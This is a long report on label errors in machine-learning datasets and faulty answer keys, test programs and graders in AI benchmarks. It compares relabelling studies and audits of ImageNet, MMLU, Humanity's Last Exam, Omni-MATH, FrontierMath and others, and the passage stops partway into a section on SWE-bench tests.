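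| Auto Benchmark Audit | Task files and, if available, records of attempts | 73% of major findings in static mode | 63–83% of known faults | Faults the agent lacks the knowledge or records to notice |

The table can't be used to rank the methods, because they were tested on different datasets and their results were checked by different judges. The cut-offs also differ, and precision usually falls as you go down a list of suspect labels. Item response theory's 95% precision applies to about 1% of the items it scored, while confident learning flagged 2% to 7% of RVL-CDIP's pages.

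The choice of method often depends on the data an auditor has. Confident learning suits a large collection of pictures or texts with a fixed set of classes, especially if the errors are scattered. If many models have already been tested on a benchmark, analysing their scores costs almost nothing. Truong and colleagues needed about a minute for 1,000 questions. An agent costs more to run, but it can examine a benchmark that no model has been tested on, and it gives reasons for its findings that a person can check.

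None of these methods can reliably find errors that all models share. If every model misses an item, a statistical method has no difference between strong and weak models to use. Land and Bikel had to remove 27 such items before fitting their curves. They read the items and judged that 22 had wrong labels and the other five were matters of taste. An auditor can still list such items and read them.

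Wrong labels are much harder to find when every model agrees with them. For example, RVL-CDIP contains placeholder pages wrongly labelled "advertisement", and all of Larson and Leach's classifiers agreed with that label. Land and Bikel removed more than 1,600 items on which every generative model agreed with the answer key. Most of those keys are probably right, but the models' answers can't be used to identify the wrong ones. An AI agent that reads the items might catch some of these errors, unless it makes the same mistake as the other models.

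Reviewers can estimate how many errors a program missed by checking a random sample of the items it did not flag. Suppose a program flags 500 of 10,000 items and reviewers confirm 300 errors. The documentation can then state that at least 3% of the labels are wrong. If reviewers also check 400 random unflagged items and find 12 errors, the error rate in that sample is 3%. About the same rate probably applies to all 9,500 unflagged items, which adds about 285 errors. The estimated error rate for the dataset is then 5.9%, nearly twice the figure from the flagged items alone.

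## Re-annotating image and text classification datasets

In 2021, Northcutt and colleagues made the first systematic count of label errors across many well-known test sets. They chose ten of the most cited open datasets of the previous twenty years, used confident learning to flag probable errors, and paid crowdworkers to check them. Later teams relabelled some datasets from scratch and usually found more errors, though they did not always define an error the same way.

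### Ten datasets in 2021

For each flagged item, the workers saw two labels in random order: the published one and a model's top prediction. They could choose either label, both or neither. Five workers judged each item, and Northcutt and colleagues counted an error if fewer than three chose the published label alone. The workers took about five seconds per image, and the checking cost $1,623 for all ten datasets. QuickDraw and Amazon Reviews had too many flagged items to check them all, so the workers checked a random sample from each, and the error rates for these two datasets are extrapolated from those samples.

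| Dataset | Items | Flagged | Checked | Confirmed errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 10,000 | 275 | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| 20 Newsgroups (online messages) | 7,532 | 93 | 93 | 82 | 1.09% |
| AudioSet (sound clips) | 20,371 | 307 | 307 | 275 | 1.35% |
| Caltech-256 (photographs) | 29,780 | 2,360 | 2,360 | 458 | 1.54% |
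| IMDB (film reviews) | 25,000 | 1,310 | 1,310 | 725 | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews (product reviews) | 9,996,437 | 533,249 | 1,000 | 732 | 3.90% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 50,000 | 5,440 | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 10,000 | 2,235 | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% |
| QuickDraw (doodles) | 50,426,266 | 6,825,383 | 2,500 | 1,870 | 10.12% |

Some of these confirmed errors are arguably correct labels under the dataset's own rules. In 20 Newsgroups, the label is the discussion group where the message was posted, and in QuickDraw, it is the word the player had to draw. Workers rejected such labels when a message seemed to belong in another group or a drawing did not look like the word. These items may still be unfair tests of a model, which receives only the message or the drawing.

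The ImageNet figure has a similar problem. For 597 of the 2,916 confirmed errors, most workers saw both classes in the picture. These labels are correct, because ImageNet's rules allow other objects in view. For another 598, no answer had a majority. That leaves 1,721 pictures, or 3.4% of the set, for which most workers chose the other label or neither.

The error rates are lower bounds on what the same crowdworkers would have found if they had checked every item, because they saw only flagged items and the calculation treats every other label as correct. Northcutt and colleagues tested that assumption on ImageNet. With an experienced labeller, they reviewed one random unflagged picture from each of the 1,000 classes and one flagged picture from each of the 934 classes that had any. The reviewers did not know which pictures the program had flagged. They looked up unfamiliar classes online,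 discussed their disagreements, and spent an average of 67 seconds per picture.

Reviewers judged 41% of the flagged labels in ImageNet's validation set and 16% of the unflagged ones to be errors. Since 89% of the images were unflagged, the crowdworkers had missed errors in about 14% of the set. Northcutt and colleagues therefore put ImageNet's true error rate closer to 20% than to the crowdworkers' 6%.

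Much of that 20% again consists of pictures that show both classes, which account for 91 of the 160 errors in the unflagged sample. Without errors of this kind, the error rate is 6.9% for unflagged pictures and 28% for flagged ones, or about 9% of the validation set. The program had not flagged roughly two thirds of the pictures with these remaining wrong labels.

### ImageNet from 6% to 12%

A year before that survey, Beyer and colleagues had collected new labels for ImageNet's validation set. They began with 19 models and kept six whose combined predictions included 97% of the labels that five experts had given to a test batch of 256 pictures. If all six models' predictions matched the original label, the researchers kept it without review. Five crowdworkers judged each of the other 24,889 pictures, answering "yes" or "no" for a proposed class only if they were 95% sure and "maybe" otherwise.

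Beyer and colleagues used the Dawid–Skene model to combine the answers. Because crowdworkers are often unsure about animal species, they counted the original label as a sixth vote on pictures with an animal label. The procedure left 3,163 pictures with no accepted label. The original label was among the accepted labels for 90% of the other 46,837. The 15.7% error rate that Guo used also counts the 3,163 pictures as errors. This is probably too high, since some of them may have had a correct label that the workers were not sure enough to confirm. But nobody reviewed the pictures on which all six models agreed with ImageNet, so any errors there remain.

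In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) examined a model's 676 apparent mistakes on 20,000 validation pictures. An earlier project had already given these pictures several acceptable labels where needed. A panel of five researchers reviewed the apparent mistakes. In one case, they used a landmark bridge to identify the city in a photograph, looked up the city's taxis, and concluded that the model had been right to call a yellow car a cab. In another, the original label was "bee", but the insect was a bee-fly, which is a kind of fly.

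The panel found that in 298 of the 676 cases, the model's answer was right or debatable, or the original label was faulty. The sample contained only pictures on which one strong model disagreed with the accepted labels, so this 44% is not an error rate for ImageNet. The sample left out any picture on which the model repeated a wrong label.

Vasudevan and colleagues also found 797 validation pictures with exact copies in the training set, and every copy had a different label from the original. The dataset's creators had apparently removed duplicates within each class but not between classes. Two different labels for the same picture can both be right if it shows two objects. The panel's labels covered 331 of the training copies, and the training label was acceptable, meaning it was on the panel's list, for 66% of those.

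Volkov and colleagues avoided the problem of selection by having people annotate all 50,000 validation images, and published the result in August 2026 as ReImageNet. Seven annotators, trained by the team but not experts on species, worked through the classes in 97 groups of similar classes. Before labelling, they studied the images in each class and wrote a working definition. They then drew boxes around objects from any of the 1,000 classes, with suggestions from models that they could accept or ignore. To check consistency, the team sometimes gave several annotators the same images without telling them.

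The 12% of pictures with a wrong original label fall into three groups:

- 2,763 pictures show objects of a single listed class, but not the one in the label.
- 1,387 show several listed classes, none of which is the one in the label.
- 1,886, or 3.8% of the set, show no object from any of the 1,000 classes.

No relabelling can repair the last group, so Volkov and colleagues leave it out when they test models.

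Volkov and colleagues also found several valid labels for 33.3% of the pictures, compared with 14.9% in the labels by Beyer and colleagues. Part of this increase reflects how thoroughly the annotators searched. At first they had to mark every visible object, including some only a few dozen pixels wide that they could recognise only from context, and Volkov and colleagues attribute the high share to this rule. The results depended so much on each annotator's persistence that the team changed the rule to objects that stand out at first glance.

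The estimated error rate rose from 5.8% to 12% mainly because people looked at the unflagged pictures. The increase is larger if both figures use the same definition of an error. Volkov and colleagues do not count a label as wrong just because a second object is in view. Without such pictures, the crowdworkers' 2021 figure is between 3.4% and 4.6%, depending on how cases with no majority are treated. The expert review from the same year gives about 9% on this basis. Chance could account for about one and a half points of the remaining gap to 12%, and different class definitions probably explain some of the rest.

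| Study | Pictures that people judged | Judges | Share with a wrong original label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beyer and colleagues | 24,889 on which models disagreed with the label or each other | Five crowdworkers each | 15.7%, including pictures left without a label |
| Northcutt and colleagues, crowd check | 5,440 flagged | Five crowdworkers each | 5.8%, including pictures with both classes |
| Northcutt and colleagues, expert check | 1,934 chosen at random within each class | At least two reviewers each | About 20%, or 9% without pictures that show both classes |
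| Vasudevan and colleagues | 676 apparent mistakes of one model | Panel of five researchers | No estimate for the whole set |
| Volkov and colleagues | All 50,000 | Seven trained annotators | About 12% |

The 12% is the best current estimate, but it depends on definitions that the team wrote after seeing the pictures. For example, WordNet defines ImageNet's class "ear, spike, capitulum" as spikes of grain, but most of the class's pictures show corn. In such cases, Volkov and colleagues preferred to rename the class rather than discard the pictures, so a strict reading of the WordNet definitions would probably count more labels as errors. The annotators may also have accepted the models' suggestions too readily. They are still checking their work in a second pass, which the team expects to change little.

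### CoNLL-2003

CoNLL-2003 is a standard test of whether a program can find names in news reports and sort them into people, organisations, locations and a miscellaneous class. Rücker and Akbik (2023), in *CleanCoNLL*, changed 7.0% of its labels, including 9.4% of those in the test set. One of the errors was "William Hill", a betting company that the original annotators had labelled as a person. Rücker and Akbik started from a version in which an earlier team had corrected 3.8% of the labels.

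Rücker and Akbik first used links to Wikipedia pages that other researchers had added to the names. In a football report, "CHINA" may link to the page for the national team, which makes it an organisation rather than a location. About a fifth of the names had no link, and some links were wrong, so they also used a model to look for inconsistencies. They divided the names into 20 batches and, for each batch, trained the model only on sentences without those names. Then they inspected every case where its prediction differed from the current label. The first round flagged 1,020 names, and they corrected 521. In a second round, the model only classified names that were already marked. This flagged 709, and they corrected 98.

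The 7.0% comes from these flags and rules, so it excludes errors that neither the links nor the model exposed. It also depends heavily on one decision about adjectives. The original guidelines put words such as "Italian" in the miscellaneous class, but the Wikipedia links had changed many of their labels to location or organisation. The new labels then differed from the original ones in 14.9% of cases. Rücker and Akbik restored the original rule for adjectives, which cut the figure by more than half. If they had kept their own rule, readers could easily have mistaken 14.9% for the share of labelling errors.

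To check the result, two annotators labelled 100 sentences on which versions of the dataset disagreed. They found about 10% of the names wrong or missing in the original and about 1% in the new version. The sample excluded sentences on which every version made the same mistake, so the remaining error rate is uncertain. Rücker and Akbik call their dataset "nearly noise-free". *NoiseBench* (2024), a benchmark for the effects of wrong training labels, uses the same labels for its test set and describes that set as noise-free, which is a stronger claim than the check supports.

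### TACRED

Each item in TACRED is a sentence with two marked phrases, labeled either "no relation" or with one of 41 relations between them, such as a person's city of birth. The creators' sample gave an error rate of 6.7%, and the later re-annotation gave 23.9%, partly because the label definitions had changed.

That re-annotation was the work of Stoica, Platanios and Poczos (2021), in *Re-TACRED*. They used crowdworkers, as the creators had, but accepted only those with a perfect score on a test of the relation definitions. One in five sentences had a known answer, and the team rejected the work of anyone who got fewer than 80% of these right. Agreement rose from a kappa of 0.54 in the original project to 0.77. (Both figures use Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two annotators.)

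Stoica and colleagues found a flaw in TACRED's original annotation procedure that would have misled even careful workers. Each marked phrase came with a type, such as "person" or "city", and workers could choose only relations that fitted the types. In a random sample of 1,000 sentences, about 5% had a wrong type. The Thomas More Law Center, for instance, was labelled a person, so workers could not select any of the relations for organisations.

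But the team also rewrote some of the definitions because the official ones had confused workers. They widened the relation for the city of an organisation's headquarters to include any city where it has an office. They also created an "identity" relation for pairs such as "Holly" and "her", which make up nearly 10% of TACRED and which the original workers had labelled inconsistently. As a result, some labels that were right under the old rules became wrong. Three quarters of all changes replaced "no relation" with a relation, as would be expected if the definitions had become broader. Because the two versions of the dataset use different rules, the 23.9% of labels that differ between them probably overstates how often the original workers broke the rules they were given.

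In *TACRED Revisited*, Alt, Gabryszak and Hennig (2020) kept the official definitions but reviewed only part of the data. They ran 49 models on the development and test sets and selected every item that at least half of the models got wrong. For comparison, they added a random sample of the items that at least 39 models got right. Annotators with training in linguistics changed about half of the labels in the first group and 8% to 9% in the second.

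Neither rate describes TACRED as a whole, because the hard items were the ones most likely to have wrong labels, and 95% of the easy test items expressed a relation, compared with about 20% of the dataset. The annotators changed 998 of the 15,509 test labels and left 13,159 unreviewed, so at least 6.4% of the test labels needed revision. This minimum is about as high as the creators' estimate. The true error rate under the official definitions is probably higher, but nobody has measured it on a large random sample.

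### All 400,000 pages of RVL-CDIP

Larson and Leach had seven undergraduate volunteers check every label in RVL-CDIP, a dataset of scanned documents, over about two years. The volunteers received batches of 1,000 pages from a single category and marked "yes", "no" or "unsure" for whether each page met written criteria for that category. The project lead reviewed every "no" and "unsure" and a sample of the "yes" answers. The team revised the criteria when an unforeseen kind of document turned up.

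| Result | Meaning | Share of pages |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | The page fits none of the 16 categories | 5.17% |
| Wrong | Another category is correct | 3.84% |
| Mixed | The page fits its own category and at least one other | 1.49% |
| Unsure | The review could not settle the label | 0.98% |

The overall error rate of 10.5% combines the first three rows. A stricter count gives 9.0% by excluding mixed pages, whose labels are correct but not the only correct ones. The largest group is pages for which no correct label exists. The team could assign a new category to only 15,366 pages, and a clean test requires removing the unknown ones.

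Error rates also varied widely between categories. Only 1.5% of résumés had a label error, compared with 17% of budgets and 31% of letters. The labels are therefore far more reliable for recognising résumés than for separating letters from memos.

The protocol could have undercounted or overcounted label errors. The students knew the published label and had to confirm or reject it, much as ImageNet's original workers did. Some may have accepted a label too easily, and the lead rechecked only a sample of those decisions. Stricter criteria than those of Larson and Leach would count more labels as errors. The annotators reached a kappa of 0.74 on a sample of 1,500 pages from five categories, so they applied the criteria fairly consistently but disagreed on some pages.

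Such a complete review is rarely practical. At the 67 seconds per item that the expert reviewers of ImageNet needed, one pass through 400,000 pages would take about 7,400 hours. Larson and Leach had earlier estimated the error rate from 1,000 random training pages in each category, 16,000 in all. With 4% of the pages, that sample came within a percentage point of the full review. It gave 8.1%, not counting mixed pages, while the full review found 9.0% in the same training set. Chance would explain a gap of only about 0.4 points. Larson and Leach suspect that annotators notice more borderline cases when they see a whole category. For example, they realised only after many pages that press releases appeared under both "news article" and "presentation", and more often under the latter.

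## Wrong answer keys in question-and-answer tests

Auditors of question-and-answer tests often count wrong keys together with unclear questions and marking mistakes. Their totals are then not label error rates.

### Faults in questions, keys and marking

MMLU, the 57-subject exam by Hendrycks and colleagues, includes a question about how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system affects US net exports and GDP. The answer in the key is that both fall, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). The key is wrong about GDP, which stays the same because statisticians add the purchase to domestic spending and then subtract it as an import.

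Other wrong keys are clerical errors. Land and Bikel give an example from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. The options include the right answer, 209.1, but the key marks 198.7 as correct. The mistake arose when the creators used a language model to write extra wrong options.

Ambiguous questions are harder to classify. In Humanity's Last Exam, one question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002 as a share of all terrestrial matter, and the key is oganesson. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* (2025) quotes objections from FutureHouse, a developer of AI agents for literature research, that people have made only five atoms of oganesson, that chemists predict it would be a solid, and that published lists of the Earth's noble gases leave it out. Whether the key is right depends on what counts as a noble gas and as terrestrial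 matter.

Some questions lack information needed to solve them. Omni-MATH, a collection of 4,428 problems from mathematics competitions, includes one that asks for the perimeter of "the figure shown" but has no figure. OpenAI's GPT-5 pointed this out and asked for the diagram, but got no credit because the answer key is 23. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) found 61 problems that had a picture in the original competition. The picture is missing from most of them in Omni-MATH.

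A question may also have more valid answers than the key allows. One virology question in MMLU has the key "Induces apoptosis via caspases", meaning the cell destroys itself. MMLU-Pro added the option that the cell explodes through rapid replication, which Land and Bikel judged equally defensible in their audit. In free-form tests, the key may omit correct answers. An Omni-MATH problem asks for all pairs of positive integers $(m,n)$ such that $mn-1$ divides $m^2+n^2$. The key lists only (2, 1), (3, 1) and their reversals. It omits infinitely many other pairs, including (9, 2), which works because 17 divides 85.

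Finally, a grader may reject a right answer because of its form, even when the question and key are both sound. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models gave the same supposedly wrong answer to 6 of 198 questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test. One of the rejected answers was "1, 2, and 4", where the key has "1, 2, 4". In another case, the models gave an energy of 1,900 kilojoules per mole, where the key has the same quantity as 11.44 kilojoules per gram. The paper counts this second case as a real mistake that the models share, which is fair only if the question made the required unit clear.

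The mix of faults varies between tests. In *From Small to Large*, Claude Opus 5.5 audited 445 medical questions on which four leading models disagreed, and 60 of its objections held up on a second check. It judged 39 of those 60 questions ambiguous or flawed and 15 to have an equally defensible alternative answer. It judged only four keys plainly wrong and two outdated. In Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, most of the faults that later reviewers found in the answer keys were incorrect answers.

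### MMLU

In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema and colleagues (2024) had people re-annotate 100 random questions from each of 30 MMLU subjects to create a dataset called MMLU-Redux. They estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions were faulty, but the share varied greatly between subjects. In virology, more than 57% of the sampled questions had a fault. The key was wrong in 30%, and 15% were unclear.

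Models sometimes gave the answer in the key on these faulty questions. Gema and colleagues suggest that the models had memorised the test, since a model that worked out the answer should not arrive at a wrong one. Memorisation plausibly explains some matches, but others are probably luck, because there are only four options. An unclear question may also still have the right key, so a model could match it by working out the answer.

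On 1 December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder released an audit that used models to choose the questions for review. They gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and found 69 where all 12 chose the same option and the key was a different one. According to EconoTimes, the key was wrong in 63 of these, and the other six remain unresolved. The models' answer was right in 61 of the 63. Of the other two, one had no fully correct option, and experts preferred a different option for the other.

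MMLU-Redux had already corrected 34 of the 63 errors, so 29 were new. The method also misses many wrong keys. MMLU-Redux had corrected 85 keys among these questions, and the models' answers unanimously contradicted only 34 of them, or 40%. Together the two audits found at least 114 wrong keys, which is 2.1% of the questions. This doesn't conflict with the 6.49% from Gema and colleagues, which also counts unclear questions and other faults.

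*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found a similar pattern in MMLU-Pro. All 37 models failed the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions, usually because the questions were hard. But on seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same option that the key marked wrong. In six of those, either the key was wrong or more than one option was right. Agreement on one such option is therefore a much better reason to suspect the key than failure alone.

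How reliably agreement among models indicates a wrong key depends on the test. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) compared eight candidate answers to each medical question it studied. When all eight agreed, they differed from the key 13.4% of the time on MedQA and 79.0% of the time on the much harder MedXpertQA. The study treats the keys as correct, so some of these cases may be key errors, but it would be surprising if most were. Yue and Vance's method worked well because strong models seldom all make the same mistake on MMLU questions. On a test at the limit of the models' ability, an auditor who trusted their agreement would replace many correct keys with wrong ones.

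Twelve models also provide less evidence than twelve independent experts would. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), six leading models chose the better of two responses. The mistakes of models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, and the six together provided about as much evidence as 1.9 independent judges. Wrong labels in the test could account for part of that correlation, because competent judges would all be marked wrong on the same items. Yue and Vance's result doesn't depend on the models' votes, since people decided whether each key was wrong.

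Cleaning older tests also helps to show which of a model's failures are real. If a model scores 95%, the other 5% could be its own mistakes or faulty items. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), Joshua Vendrow and colleagues revised examples from fifteen popular tests to remove wrong and ambiguous items, and called the results "platinum" benchmarks. Leading models of the time still failed some of the remaining questions, including elementary-school word problems, so their errors on the original tests were not all due to faulty items.

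### Marking mistakes in Omni-MATH

Free-form answers are harder to mark than multiple-choice ones because a correct answer can take many forms. Test creators often use a language model as a judge to compare each answer with the key. Ballon and colleagues studied how faults in a test combine with the judge's mistakes.

A mathematician on the team read every Omni-MATH problem twice. The team edited 647 of the 4,428 problem statements and tagged 247 problems as unsuitable for ordinary marking. The tagged problems include the ones with pictures and 115 that ask for a proof, where the answer key may be only "Yes, proven". Another 54 ask for an estimate, which the original competitions scored by how close it was to the correct answer. One of GPT-5's estimates would have earned 18.44 of 20 points in the competition, but the judge marked it wrong.

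Five models then answered the other 4,181 problems, and two judges marked them. One was Omni-Judge, which the creators of Omni-MATH had trained for the purpose, and the other was GPT-5 mini. They disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers. Two mathematicians reviewed 100 of these disagreements and traced 14 to faults in the dataset. In the rest, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time, mostly because it could not tell whether two expressions were equivalent. For example, it rejected the answer

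$$\left\lceil \frac{n(n+1)}{3} \right\rceil \quad\text{where the key was}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{n}\min(n+1-i,\;2i-1).$$

The two expressions are equal. For $n=4$, for instance, both give 7.

The 96.4% is a share of the judges' disagreements, not of all answers. It implies that Omni-Judge mismarked about 7% of GPT-5's answers, plus any on which both judges made the same mistake. But GPT-5's total score was almost the same under either judge, because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers roughly cancelled out. They did not cancel out for every model. Omni-Judge gave one of the five models a score 3.3 points lower than GPT-5 mini did on the easiest quarter of the problems, and 12 points lower on the hardest quarter.

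Model judges do better when answers have a simple form. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a benchmark built from the Korean university entrance exam, used GPT-5 as its judge and checked its grading against fixed rules on questions with whole-number answers. The judge and the rules agreed on 99.31% of 70,431 answers. The rules could not extract a final answer in about a quarter of the runs, so the comparison leaves out the answers that were hardest to read.

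A better judge cannot make up for errors in the answer key. GPT-5 fully solved the problem about pairs of integers, but GPT-5 mini marked it wrong because it was instructed to treat the key as correct. Ballon and colleagues audited the problem statements but not the keys, and 11 of the 100 disagreements they reviewed involved a wrong or incomplete key. The "clean" label on part of their revised dataset, Omni-MATH-2, therefore applies only to the problem statements.

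### Humanity's Last Exam

The 2,500 public questions of Humanity's Last Exam went through two rounds of expert review. In the first, reviewers did not have to verify the author's full explanation of an answer if that would take more than five minutes. The second round selected the best questions. After the release, the creators ran a bug bounty inviting the public to report faults. Scale AI, which made the exam with the Center for AI Safety, also describes removing questions that a web search could easily answer and replacing some from a reserve pool. These changes made answers harder to look up but did not test whether the answer keys were correct.

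In 2025 FutureHouse used human experts and its own research tools to check the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It found that peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted 29% of the answers, with a margin of 3.7 percentage points. One question asks how long a single-dose ampule remains usable once punctured in a sterile environment, and the answer key gives one hour. FutureHouse and an independent expert read the US pharmacy standard as applying the one-hour limit to vials and requiring ampules to be used immediately. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse also released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

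The exam's creators responded with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions. Experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers, according to the revised paper by Phan and colleagues, as quoted in *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*. If a single dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question, the figure rose to 25%, which is close to FutureHouse's. Much of the dispute is therefore about how many experts must object before a question is flagged. Neither review's figures apply to the whole exam, since both reviews covered only a few subjects.

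In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. The team works at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. Outside experts first judged each question, answer and explanation. Several models then attempted the question eight times, and a program compared their answers with the key. Alibaba's own experts made the final decision using both kinds of evidence.

They accepted 668 questions unchanged. For each question that seemed repairable, two outside teams independently proposed corrections, and the internal experts chose one or combined them, which produced 1,143 repaired questions. The remaining 689 are in a separate "uncertain" set, with notes on what kind of expert could settle them.

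The 73% includes some repairs that changed only the explanation, which is not scored, and others that fixed notation, so it does not measure how much of the exam was wrong. Many uncertain questions come from engineering and the humanities, where the team did not attempt systematic repairs, so their status reflects the limits of the review more than the quality of the keys.

The scores better indicate how many repairs mattered. The table shows results on the text-only questions. "Revised" means that the team changed the question or the key.

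| Model | All questions, before | All questions, after | Revised questions, before | Revised questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

For all four models, the gain on the whole set is about 26% of the gain on the revised questions. If the other questions stayed the same, roughly a quarter of the text-only exam's questions must have had their text or answer key changed. The figures also imply that GPT-5.2 scored about 40% on the unrevised questions, which is lower than its score on the revised questions after they were corrected. This fits the exam's entry filter, which favoured solvable questions with wrong keys.

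Some of the gain may come from the method, because experts who see that several models agree on an answer may be more inclined to adopt it. The repairs also involve judgement. One question is about speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects it. The task is to give the acceptance rate when the same model does both. The original key was "less than 1", because rounding differences on real hardware can cause rejections. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is correct in theory.

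The exam's creators have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath's problems are original and unpublished, and Epoch AI had mathematicians review each one before release. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024), in *FrontierMath*, reported that second reviews of a random subsample had found errors in about 1 problem in 20. A year later, in *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), Epoch AI gave the original estimate as 7%, reported known uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems, and assumed an error rate of 10% to be safe.

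In January 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* recorded faults in two problems from Tier 4, the hardest level. The grading program had rejected correct answers to one problem from five versions of OpenAI's models, and the other problem had an error in its statement. A public sample problem was also misstated, and several models had correctly answered it as worded.

Epoch AI then began an AI-assisted review of the whole benchmark. On 11 May 2026, it reported in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that about a third of the problems had been flagged for fatal errors, and it announced a full human review. Version 2, released on 12 June, corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. A mid-November copy of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists no further corrections.

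Chance cannot explain the rise from 5% to 42%. If 42% of the problems had been faulty in 2024, there would have been less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding at most one faulty problem in a random sample of 20. Epoch AI added problems after the first estimate, but the second reviewers most likely missed many errors. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical", and a reviewer who follows a plausible argument may not notice a small slip.

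The low estimate also affected conclusions about what models could solve. By October 2025, models had solved 57% of the private problems in Tiers 1–3 at least once. Epoch AI guessed that repeated attempts would not raise this above 70%, allowed for errors in another 10%, and concluded that about 20% of the problems were probably out of reach for the models of the time. The later audit found faults in 43% of the problems in these tiers. Some of the problems that seemed too hard must have been impossible to get right, although the published figures do not show how many.

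Scores rose after the corrections, while the ranking of models stayed similar. Few models have published results on both versions:

| Model | Version | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1 | 50% | 38% | Epoch AI |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 51.7% | 35.4% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | – | about 75% | The Decoder, from Epoch AI |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 87% | 88% | Epoch AI |

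The version 1 figures come from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* (2026) is the source for GPT-5.5 on version 2.

GPT-5.5's Tier 4 score more than doubled from version 1 to version 2, and the corrections could account for most of the increase. The model scored 35.4% on version 1, or 17 of 48 private problems, and version 2 has 41. If it had newly solved all 12 corrected problems and none of the problems it had already solved were removed, it would have scored 29 of 41, or 71%. The rest of the increase could be due to different test settings or ordinary variation between runs.

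### How the audits differ

| Audit | Who judged | Role of models | What the audit covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | Human annotators | None in choosing questions | 100 random questions in each of 30 subjects |
| Yue and Vance | Researchers and experts | Unanimous answers selected the questions | 69 of 5,406 questions |
| Omni-MATH-2 | One mathematician for the questions, two for the disagreements | Answers visible in the disagreements | All 4,428 questions, but few keys |
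| FutureHouse | Experts | Research tools helped look for evidence | Text-only chemistry and biology |
| HLE-Verified | Outside and internal experts | Answers visible before the final decision | All 2,500 questions |
| FrontierMath version 2 | Human reviewers | AI-assisted review flagged problems | The whole benchmark |
| *From Small to Large* | Claude Opus 5.5 | Answers selected most questions but stayed hidden from the judge | 612 medical questions |

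The percentages from these audits can't be compared without this information. Yue and Vance's 63 of 69 measures how often a strong warning sign correctly indicated a fault, while the 6.49% from Gema and colleagues is an estimate of the share of questions with faults in a whole test.

Reviewers who see a well-argued alternative from the models can find an error that would otherwise take hours to spot, but they may also accept a mistake that the models share. The medical audit avoided this influence by having the judge choose its own answer before rating the key, without seeing the other models' answers. But the judge was also a language model and may have made the same mistakes. On 94 questions, all the models failed and at least eight agreed on another answer. The judge objected to the key on 59 of these, and on 45 of the 59 it had chosen the same answer as those models. *From Small to Large*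 releases the objections for clinicians to review.

The medical audit also included 60 random questions that all twelve models had answered in line with the key. Methods that start from disagreement skip such questions. The audit's totals imply that objections to at most six of the 60 were upheld, so up to 10% of these apparently easy questions may have been faulty, but the sample is too small to establish the rate.

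## Faulty test programs in coding benchmarks

Coding benchmarks use test programs instead of an answer key because the same bug can have many correct fixes. A faulty test can reject a correct solution or accept a wrong one.

### From a bug report to a graded task

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the 2,294 tasks in *SWE-bench* from the history of 12 open-source Python projects. They began with about 90,000 pull requests (code changes proposed to a project) and kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved a reported problem (an "issue"), and that changed the project's tests. At least one test had to fail before the change and pass after it.

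A model receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix. It then edits the code to produce a set of changes, called a patch. The benchmark runs two groups of hidden tests on the result. Tests that failed before the original fix must now pass, to show the patch solves the problem. Tests that passed both before and after that fix must still pass, to show the patch breaks nothing else. The model gets credit only if every test in both groups passes.

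The projects' developers wrote these tests to check one particular fix, often after discussions that the model cannot see. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* sorts the resulting faults into four main categories:

- Tests are too strict if they require details of the code that the instructions leave open.
- Instructions are incomplete if they omit behaviour that the tests check and that a developer could not reasonably infer.
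- Tests are too weak if they check only part of the requested change.
- Instructions are misleading if they point to the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

Weak tests raise scores by accepting incomplete solutions. The other three faults lower scores by rejecting correct ones.

### A function name the model has to guess

In one task from the pylint project, a strict test rejects good work. One of pylint's tools, pyreverse, draws diagrams of the classes in a Python program. A user complained that it ignored type hints, notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. For a parameter written as `a: str = None`, the user wanted the diagram to show "a : String".

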